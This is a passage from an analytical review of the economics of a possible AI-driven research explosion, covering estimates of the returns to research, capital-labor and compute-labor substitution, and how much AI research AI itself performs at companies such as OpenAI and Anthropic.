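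The growth rates also come from different periods. Most of the data on research labor begin in late 2022, while the price study starts in April 2024 and the training studies mainly cover the decade before 2023. If research staff grew more slowly in that decade, dividing the decade's efficiency gains by recent staff growth makes r_E too low. Which staff are counted matters even more. The baseline uses leading AI companies, which more than double their staff each year, but research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23% a year. Dividing by the sector-wide rate would raise r_E to about 4.4. That rate may be the better comparison for open-weight models, whose developers draw on published work from the whole field.

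Staff numbers measure research effort only while AI does little of the research. That was a reasonable assumption for most of the data, but it no longer holds at some companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the speedup that METR found at Anthropic to about October 2025. Anyone repeating the calculation with newer data would have to count AI's work as well, because staff numbers alone would understate the growth in research effort and make the returns look too high.

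The model also leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. If AI becomes better than any person at choosing experiments, the model treats this only as greater efficiency on that task, not as a gain in the value of every experiment.

The model assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it does not cover full automation. If AI took over all of them, the capability condition would no longer apply and efficiency alone would decide the outcome. Efficiency improves fast enough in 56% of draws, almost the same as the 58% in which progress initially accelerates in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. This agreement only weakly supports either figure, because both depend on a range for the returns to research that extends well above and below 1.

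## Measurements of the returns to research

The results of Davidson and Houlden's simulation and of Tadepalli's depend more on the returns to research, r, than on any other input. Every available estimate of r compares how fast some technology improved with how fast research on it grew. Both rates are hard to measure, and published estimates of r range from about 0.25 for the whole US economy to about 7 for computer hardware.

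### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method of estimating r, the returns to research, divides the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production*, by the Epoch AI researchers Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, applies this method to image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every 9 months. The method gives an r of 1.45, which implies that the number of researchers publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months.

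This shortcut is exact only if both quantities have been growing at steady rates, and it can be badly wrong otherwise. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, became about 55% more efficient each year between 2013 and 2024, while research effort, measured by the number of tests its developers ran each day, grew by 23% a year. The ratio of these growth rates is 2.4, which would mean strongly increasing returns. But Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho got an r of only 0.83 when they fitted the full idea production function to 255 measurements of the program's strength, allowing for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks.

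The two estimates differ because Stockfish was far from steady growth. At r = 0.83, research effort growing by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. In the fitted model, the rest of the 55% growth is temporary, so the simple ratio overstates the returns to research. Even the better estimate may be biased, because faster progress may lead developers to run more tests.

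### Separating λ from β

The best-known estimate for a whole economy comes from Bloom and colleagues (2020). They measured research effort by dividing US spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Their own method, which assumes λ = 1, gives 0.32.

*Estimating Idea Production* fits the full equation to the same data and finds a similar r of about 0.25. But its estimates of the separate exponents are too imprecise to be of much use, with λ at 1.3 (standard error roughly 0.8) and β at 5.4 (standard error roughly 2.5). Research effort and productivity rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations.

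The data do not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that more research had no effect on productivity. The estimate of r is therefore reasonably precise only if we assume that this measure of research drives productivity.

Older studies disagree just as much. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects regressions in which estimates of λ range from 0.10 to 0.85. Estimates of the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries imply values of β from −0.44 to 0.98, so ideas get easier to find in some studies and harder in others. The disagreement about β matters even if the estimate of r is right, because β helps determine how fast progress accelerates.

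### The published estimates

For most kinds of software, researchers know only one average rate of improvement over a period of years. *Estimating Idea Production* therefore uses Bayesian inference to estimate r. It starts from a wide distribution, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37, and gives more weight to the values that best explain the observed rate. Ho and Whitfill used the same method for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measuring research effort by the number of published papers.

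The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the US economy and chess, and 90% intervals for the other fields. Tadepalli lists Ho and Whitfill's figures and derives the chess interval from the estimate's standard error.

| Field | Source | Measure of research effort | r | Interval | Includes 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Bloom and colleagues | Spending divided by wages | 0.32 | – | – |
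| US economy | *Estimating Idea Production* | Same data | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.36 | No |
| Computer chess | *Estimating Idea Production* | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Yes |
| Linear programming | *Estimating Idea Production* | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Yes |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Yes |
| Computer vision | *Estimating Idea Production* | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Yes |
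| Reinforcement learning | *Estimating Idea Production* | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Yes |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | No |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | *Estimating Idea Production* | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | No |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | Davidson, cited by Eth and Davidson | Research spending | About 5 | – | – |
| Computer hardware, long run | Davidson, cited by Eth and Davidson | Research spending | About 7 | – | – |

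Only two of the software intervals lie entirely above 1, and neither is strong evidence. The interval for language models starts at 1.07, so a small change in the data could move its lower end below 1. For logic-puzzle solvers, the rate of improvement comes from combining the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a remark in one study that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

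The intervals are also too narrow, because they assume that the chosen measure of research effort is correct. Some of the fitted exponents are implausible. The median λ for computer vision is 1.41, so doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 2.7. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge this problem and hope that the ratio λ/β is about right even when the separate exponents are wrong.

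The hardware estimates may be too high. They attribute all of the improvement in chips to research, but Eth and Davidson point out that chips also became cheaper because factories grew larger and workers gained experience. Bloom and colleagues also studied chips, and critics consider their measure of research effort especially doubtful for that industry. The high value matters a great deal in the threshold formula, which gives chip research five times the weight of software research.

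Eth and Davidson's best guess for software is that r is between 1 and 4 under current conditions. Like Davidson and Houlden, they raise estimates such as those above to account for improvements made after the main training run and for gains in capability. Neither adjustment comes from a direct measurement.

### Whose research counts?

It is not obvious which research to count as effort toward a given technology. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of light because they could not build a series that covered all the research behind it, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Language models raise the same problem. For example, they rely on residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of papers about language misses some of the research behind them. Counting more fields would probably raise r, since research across a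 broad field tends to grow more slowly than research in its newest part, but it would also include many papers that contributed nothing to language models.

The computing power that researchers use for experiments is another missing input. Ho and Whitfill's second method includes it, using data from OpenAI after late 2022. They estimate that software efficiency grew by 1.1 log points a year, staff by 0.85 and spending on computing power by 1.3. With staff as the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3.

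Staff and computing power grew together, so their growth rates alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed. Ho and Whitfill infer the split from spending, since a company that spends efficiently would spend more on whichever input contributes more. Computing power accounts for roughly two thirds of OpenAI's research budget. Using that share as the weight on computing power gives research effort growth of (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15 log points a year, and an r of about 0.96.

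The r of 0.96 applies when staff and computing power both grow. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed and only the supply of researchers grows. If a third of the effect of research comes from labor, the relevant r is a third of 0.96, or 0.32.

The same correction lowers the estimate of r for language models based on papers from 1.89 to 0.63, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.07, most of which is below 1. But the correction assumes that each input's contribution equals its share of spending, and that labor's share would stay at a third when AI researchers are abundant and chips are not.

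### How fast is software improving?

Uncertainty about the rate of progress is at least as large as uncertainty about research effort. The usual estimate for language models is that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls to a third every year, a threefold improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026, instead gives a best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. It says that a change from threefold to tenfold should raise estimates of r "several-fold", but because r is a ratio of growth rates, it would rise only by a factor of ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. Across the 80% interval, the central estimate of 1.89 would range from about 1.2 to 6.7 with no change in the data on research.

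The interval is wide partly because the usual statistical model assumes all developers have equally good software at any given time. Dropping that assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions another measure, the computing power needed to match GPT-2's original training result. That amount fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This measure covers only one modest level of performance, and gains may be larger for bigger models.

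Faster measured progress doesn't necessarily mean higher returns to research, because some of it depends on larger training runs or on distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an older language model, BERT, and took about 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. After weighing the faster progress against its dependence on computing power, Anson Ho, who wrote the essay, considers a software intelligence explosion somewhat less likely than he did before.

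These problems are even greater for another figure from Epoch AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If all of that decline came from software progress, dividing its rate by the growth rate of research staff in Tadepalli's baseline would give an r of 3.

However, the cost of using AI can also fall because chips become cheaper, because competition lowers sellers' profits, or through distillation, which would be harder to sustain with a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues' correction for cheaper hardware would reduce the 13-fold figure to about 9-fold and r to about 2.6, without accounting for the other causes.

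The rate also varies greatly between tests. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a fall of more than 80-fold a year. Tuning a model to a benchmark can also reduce the cost of reaching a given score by more than it reduces the cost of using the model for research.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

The estimates so far concern what would happen once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough, while people still do much of the work, for AI progress to keep speeding up without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

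(returns to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (gain in AI capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

They set the first quantity to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The score rises by about 4.5 points each time effective compute doubles, or 6.5 points for each increase of 1 in its natural log. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

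Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The condition requires that switching to Opus 4.8 make Anthropic 15% more productive at research. The 15% applies to each point, so a model that gained three points would have to raise productivity by roughly half.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI did not speed up engineers at the start of that period. For the end, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which implies a productivity gain of 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would mean only about 4% per point. They conclude that the loop is not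 yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

An average over 16 points can hide a rapid rise in the gain per point. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of them would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns to research are 2.1 and the required gain falls to 7% per point. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, but the 4% estimate would not.

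Newer data on research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI coders accounted for even a tenth of research spending, its growth would add almost as much to the growth of research effort as everything else combined. For the same rate of software progress, the estimated returns to research would then be little more than half as high.

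Cunningham and colleagues also suggest calculating the gain in research effort from spending. Earlier studies of AI performance imply that one more point on the index is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI gives the gain in total research effort. For total effort to rise 15% per point, running AI would have to account for about half of research spending if the 30% figure is right, and all of it if the 15% figure is right. AI companies do not publish that share. If they did, outsiders would not have to rely on engineers' beliefs about their own productivity to see how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

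### From human researchers to AI researchers

Almost all the evidence on r comes from research by people. To apply it to AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that human staff, AI workers and experiments add up to one quantity of research effort, and that only this total affects how quickly new ideas arrive. On this view, ideas become harder to find because of which ideas are left, and the difficulty is the same for any researcher.

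Research may have higher returns when AI does it than when people do, for two reasons. When a field expands quickly, its new recruits may be less productive than its existing researchers. A count of researchers then exaggerates the growth in effort and makes r look too low. Copies of the same AI would not have this problem. Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to duplicate less of each other's work, because they can share memories and databases in ways people cannot. That would raise λ and, if β stayed the same, raise r in proportion.

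But full automation would push research far outside the conditions in which anyone has measured r. Ho and Whitfill note that the idea production function was designed for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion could multiply research effort by a thousand within a few years, and limits on parallel research might then matter much more than they do in the historical data.

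Past estimates also measure research effort by the number of researchers, whereas AI improves largely by becoming smarter. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would achieve little. If intelligence matters much more than numbers, an advance in AI could add far more research effort than one would predict from human data. But AI's intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than its efficiency, so r would be lower if it measured progress in intelligence.

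The direction of past research adds to the uncertainty. Many of the methods human researchers have found work best in large training runs, perhaps because the researchers expected computing power to keep growing. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs. Cunningham and colleagues think such methods could still make rapid progress possible, although the historical record contains little evidence of how many exist.

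In a July 2026 test, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared the cost of their improvements with the cost of improvements by human contributors. People needed about $2,500 of labor for each further 1% increase in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. In this test, returns to AI labor fell much faster than returns to human labor.

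The result comes from one small project, and the agents' cost curve comes from a single run. The agents also cannot yet do all of a researcher's work. The result may show mainly that they cannot find harder improvements, a limit that better AI could remove. But it is a reason not to assume that spending more on today's agents would produce the returns measured for people.

### Experiments that could measure r

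Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of historical data would add little and that experiments would be more informative. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how many useful innovations they find. Other experiments would test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much software progress comes from better data. Testing methods at the largest scale would require as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it.

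Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying both labor and computing power across research teams. Because extra human staff are expensive, a company could give teams different amounts of AI labor instead. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be opinions, but they would bear on how labor and computing power combine, which historical growth rates cannot show.

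A single experiment of this kind would measure λ and the importance of computing power, but not β. To measure β, a company would have to repeat the experiment as its software improved and see how much less progress the same effort produced each time. Apart from METR's test of AI agents, these are still proposals. The randomized trials would have to take place inside AI companies, which would need to divert staff and chips from their own projects.

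## Measurements of substitution and of the speed of automation

Even high returns to research cannot sustain explosive growth if research effort stops growing. Whether it keeps growing once AI labor is plentiful depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, and on how quickly AI takes over tasks. Fast automation can make up for a low σ. When AI does 90% of the tasks, lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the ceiling on research output from 100 times to 27 times what people could produce alone. Raising the automated share to 96% brings the ceiling back to about 100 times.

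Measuring σ is harder than it sounds, partly because the models use the same letter for three different things:

- substitution between capital and labor in the whole economy
- substitution between one task and another
- substitution between the computing power for experiments and the researchers in an AI company

Economists have estimated substitution between capital and labor for decades. Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of substitution between computing power and researchers. Nobody has measured substitution between tasks in AI research, although that is the σ most of the task-based models need.

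### Capital and labor

When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms use more machines per worker. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which capital per worker rises for each 1% rise in this relative cost. At σ = 0.5, a 10% rise increases capital per worker by about 5%.

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Chirinko (2008) favored a range of 0.4 to 0.6 in the survey *σ: The Long and Short of It*. For American manufacturing, Oberfield and Raval (2021) found values of 0.5 to 0.7 in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*. A meta-analysis by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) gave a wider range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole US economy, which Epoch AI cites for GATE's default.

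The lowest figure comes from Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), who collected more than 3,000 published estimates in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for weak methods and for journals' tendency to publish higher values. Trammell and Korinek cite this work to support their view that σ between capital and labor is currently no higher than 1.

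The difference between 0.4 and 0.7 greatly changes how much AI could raise output. Automating 90% of tasks could raise output at most 46-fold if σ between tasks were 0.4, but up to about 2,150-fold if it were 0.7.

Past data may also be a poor guide to what AI will do. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, firms can use a machine either as equipment for workers or as a robot that replaces them. While robots are too expensive, firms buy only equipment, and an economist would measure σ = 1. Robots become worth building when

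capital per worker > (price of a robot that does one person's work) × α/(1−α)

where α is the share of income that equipment earns. From then on, an extra robot is a perfect substitute for an extra worker. Suppose α is one third and capital per worker is $200,000. At a robot price of $500,000, σ is still 1, but at $300,000 it is infinite. No data from before the switch would show that it was coming.

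### Why AI research may differ from the economy

Models that use a capital–labor estimate as their σ between tasks also risk counting some substitution twice. When machines become cheaper, firms buy more of them for the tasks machines already do and give them some tasks that people used to do. Long-run estimates include both responses, so they should be higher than σ between tasks. GATE and Tadepalli's model both take their σ of 0.61 from such estimates, but they also model AI taking over tasks as a separate process. This suggests that 0.61 is too high for these models, and that the right value may be closer to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use.

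Estimates for a whole economy include adjustments that a research group cannot make. Oberfield and Raval found that individual factories substitute less easily than manufacturing as a whole, because some of the adjustment happens when customers switch to products that need less of the expensive input. But a research group can adapt in another way, by choosing questions that suit the inputs it has. For example, a company with plenty of AI labor and few chips might work on better training data instead of running large experiments. So it is unclear whether σ is higher or lower in AI research than in manufacturing.

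Another problem is that economists estimate σ from wages and machine prices that diverge by a few percent a year, while in the AI models one input grows a thousandfold. A company that can easily operate with 20% fewer people per machine may be unable to operate with 99.9% fewer, and a constant σ cannot represent this.

The little evidence about tasks within AI research is qualitative. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its AI model Claude writes more code. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup of a process when only some of its steps become faster. The law corresponds to σ = 0. Under it, if coding took 80% of the time and became instant, the whole process would be five times as fast. But code review would become a bottleneck at any σ below 1,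 so Anthropic's experience does not show whether σ is 0 or 0.8. The bottleneck would disappear if AI learned to review code reliably.

### Computing power and researchers

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of computing power in AI research: running experiments, running AI workers and training new models. A shortage for any of these uses could slow progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimate how well researchers can substitute for the computing power used in experiments.

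They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method resembles the one for capital and labor:

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

This gives σ = 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu's second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. Testing an idea at close to full size takes more computing power as AI systems grow, so they divide a company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of these experiments it can run. When they add training compute to the equation, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, hiring more researchers without running more experiments would not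 speed up progress.

The two versions disagree because computing power became much cheaper while experiments became more expensive. As the price of computing power fell relative to wages, companies bought so much more of it that labor's share of research spending shrank, as happens when two inputs are good substitutes. But training runs grew faster than the price of computing power fell, so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spend a growing share of their budget on an input that is becoming more expensive, they probably cannot replace it with labor.

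Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right. If the first were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, yet it changed it completely. But the second version depends more on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

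Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, which is partly why the equation fits the data almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The near-zero estimate then means only that, controlling for training compute, staff numbers did not vary with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

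They also repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with raw computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

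The estimate in the last row uses general wages in each company's region to reduce the risk that it reflects some other change, such as better research tools, that raised both pay and the use of computing power.

Whitfill and Wu describe the first two columns of results as qualitatively similar across the tests of sample and method. But a different calculation of compute prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. An explosion with a fixed stock of chips would then require ideas to get easier to find, instead of just r > 1. The standard error of the lower estimate is about 0.1, so the data do not exclude a value slightly above 1.

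Even if σ is close to zero, learning more from small experiments could relax the constraint. If researchers can learn as much from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips support a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as constant, but if AI researchers kept finding ways to learn from smaller experiments, the number of useful tests could keep growing without more chips.

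All of these estimates come from a decade in which computing power became abundant relative to people. In a software intelligence explosion, research labor would instead become abundant relative to computing power, and the data don't show that σ would be the same in that case.

Newer evidence from inside AI companies is mostly secret. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

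A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a rough check on how much computing power matters relative to staff. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If those two losses are equally harmful and σ is 1, the weight w on computing power solves w × ln 0.7 = (1−w) × ln 0.6. This gives 59% for computing power and 41% for staff, close to the two thirds and one third that Ho and Whitfill inferred from OpenAI's spending. However, the answers are hypothetical, and OpenAI would have to ask about cuts of several sizes to estimate σ itself.

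### Bottlenecks in different fields of research

Research outside AI companies has other bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models a research team that can spend a fixed budget on people or machines. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. (Charles Jones, who introduced the idea production function, is a different economist.)

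In this model, progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and σ, which Benjamin Jones assumes is below 1. Compared with a team that has no machines, progress is faster by a factor of

[f × C^(−(1−σ)) + (1−f)]^(−1/(1−σ))

where C is how much more work a dollar buys from machines than from people on the tasks that machines can do. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and σ is 0.5. If AI is 100 times as cost-effective as people, the team progresses 3.3 times as fast. A further hundredfold improvement raises this only to 3.9 times.

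Benjamin Jones uses the model to study what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". If AI becomes 1% more productive at the tasks it already does, the rate of progress rises by 1% times AI's share of the research budget. That share shrinks as AI improves, because the team spends more of the budget on the tasks that still need people. In the example above, AI's share falls from 9% to 1%, so even very large improvements eventually make almost no difference.

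The important tasks vary by field. To develop a cancer drug, researchers may have to identify a mutation, work out what the affected protein does, find a compound that interferes with it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. An economist who wants to use confidential US Census data needs official approval and access to a secure data center. AI could speed up the analysis in both cases without shortening clinical trials or government approvals.

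Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions, also finds large differences between fields. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports an estimated gain in scientific output of about twofold in computational fields with current technology. Some scenarios reach 16-fold, but laboratory work limits progress in biology and chemistry. AI research is mostly computational, so it may escape some of these limits. Fast automation in AI research would therefore be weak evidence about general research, which has its own term in the threshold formula of Davidson and colleagues.

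### How much AI research can AI do?

AI companies have begun to publish figures related to the automation share f, but none of them measures f itself.

OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes reports the following figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

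Success also depends on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, which perhaps exclude decisions about what to study. If researchers delegated 40% of their work and agents completed 46% of that, AI would do about 18% of the work. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign. The figures understate how much the agents have improved if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

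An average success rate also doesn't show how many types of task agents have fully taken over, which matters for bottlenecks. An average of 46% could mean that agents have taken over nearly half of the types, if they always succeed at those and always fail at the rest. But it could also mean that they succeed 46% of the time at every type and have fully taken over none, because people still have to check the results and redo more than half of the work.

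The pace of improvement gives a rough comparison with Tadepalli's model, which infers the speed of automation from time horizons. The failure rate on the shorter tasks fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, or by 0.61 log points a year, and the rate on the longer tasks fell by 0.50 log points a year. If failure rates tracked the share of work that only people can do, automation would be much slower than the 2.5 log points a year that time horizons imply. With the other inputs at their baselines, r_C would be about 0.8 or 0.7, below the threshold of 1. But these failure rates are for fixed task lengths, so they may not track that share closely.

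Anthropic has published a measure that is closer to f. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three indicators: how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic's figure for work that AI completed with only high-level supervision was 26% in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

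This percentage could be higher or lower than f. It leaves out tasks that AI performs under closer supervision, which would make f higher than the percentage. But high-level supervision is also human work, and it could become a bottleneck as AI labor grows. The percentage also depends on how Anthropic divides research into tasks and how much weight each task gets. A day spent choosing a research direction may matter far more than a day spent fixing software.

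Two observations five months apart are also too few to forecast from. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic comes close to full automation by the end of 2027. An S-shaped curve through the two observations, 1% and 26%, would give almost 100% by then. If the human share instead kept shrinking by the same proportion every five months, AI would do about 71% of the work. With σ at 0.5, 71% automation could raise research output at most 12-fold, and 99% automation at most 10,000-fold.

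Spending data could help separate automation from substitution. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice and propose tracking capital's share of spending on AI research, among other measures. In Benjamin Jones's model, AI's share of the budget falls if AI only gets better at tasks it already does, and rises if it takes over new ones. A rising share would therefore suggest that f is increasing.

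OpenAI's figures are consistent with a rising share. In October, the median researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. But OpenAI says a shift to more expensive models may explain part of the increase. The company may also still be learning how to use agents, whereas in the model, research teams already divide their budgets optimally. The spending share would also have to exclude chips used for experiments, which are capital but do not replace researchers in the same way.

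### How automation can make up for low substitution

Take again a company with 100 human researchers and AI labor worth 1,000 more, but suppose that AI can at first do 80% of the research tasks. If σ is 0.5 and people do only the tasks that AI cannot, total research output is

1 / [f²/(AI labor) + (1−f)²/(human labor)]

or as much as 962 human researchers would produce on their own. AI labor then grows a hundredfold, to 100,000. If AI can still do only 80% of the tasks, output rises to 2,461, about 2.6 times the original level. If the share rises to 98%, output reaches about 73,500, or 76 times the original level. The staff can now concentrate on a tenth as many tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labor.

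The 98% is just above the 97.6% that Davidson and colleagues' speed-of-automation condition requires for a hundredfold rise in AI labor. The table shows the same calculation for other values of σ.

| σ between tasks | Growth in output if f stays at 80% | Growth in output if f rises to 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 31-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.6-fold | 76-fold |
| 0.7 | 10-fold | 90-fold |

Research output grows more with σ at 0.3 and fast automation than with σ at 0.7 and no further automation.

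Recent trends suggest that AI labor would grow tenfold a year, or a hundredfold in two years. If the human share of tasks shrank by 1.7% a year, as in Jones and Tonetti's data on American business, f would rise only from 80% to 81% in that time, and with σ at 0.5 output would grow 2.7-fold. If the human share shrank at the rate in Anthropic's figures, f would reach 95% and output would grow 31-fold. If it shrank at the rate that time horizons imply, f would reach 99.9% and output would grow just over 100-fold.

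These gains are in research labor alone. If the computing power for experiments does not grow, progress also depends on how well labor can replace it. With the weights from OpenAI's survey, a 76-fold increase in labor would raise total research effort 21-fold if σ between labor and computing power is 2.58, as in Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, and sixfold if σ is 1. If σ is close to zero, as in their second estimate, research effort would hardly rise.

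## Modeling choices that the reported probabilities leave out

A 76-fold increase in research labor helps only if a company can put that much labor to work at once. The idea production function allows for diminishing returns through λ but sets no limit on how much labor can be used, so enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Trammell argues in a July 2026 essay for Epoch AI that this is implausible. A Monte Carlo simulation cannot reveal such a problem because every draw uses the same equation.

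### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join it, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times, and some steps cannot start until others finish.

AI research has similar limits. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating it and learn from each other's results. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelization technology" and gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents. At any moment, these tools set a ceiling on how much research labor is useful. This ceiling would remain even if AI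 did every task, unlike the one in Tadepalli's model, which comes from tasks that only people can do.

Useful research effort is then the available labor or the ceiling, whichever is smaller. With P for the ceiling, a minimal version of the idea production function is:

dA/dt = δ min(R, P)^λ A^(1−β)

Trammell develops the full theory in a paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, and distinguishes three cases in the essay:

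- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research labor grows, the usual result survives.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but does not make it keep rising.

The minimal version shows how small the differences can be. The table is for the simple loop with r = 1.25 (λ = 1 and β = 0.8), under the assumption that the ceiling limits research from the start.

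| Rise in the ceiling each time AI labor doubles | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 0.87 | Infinity after 7.7 times the first doubling |
| 87% | 0.93 | Infinity after about 15 times the first doubling |
| 74% | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 62% | 1.07 | Growth slows down |

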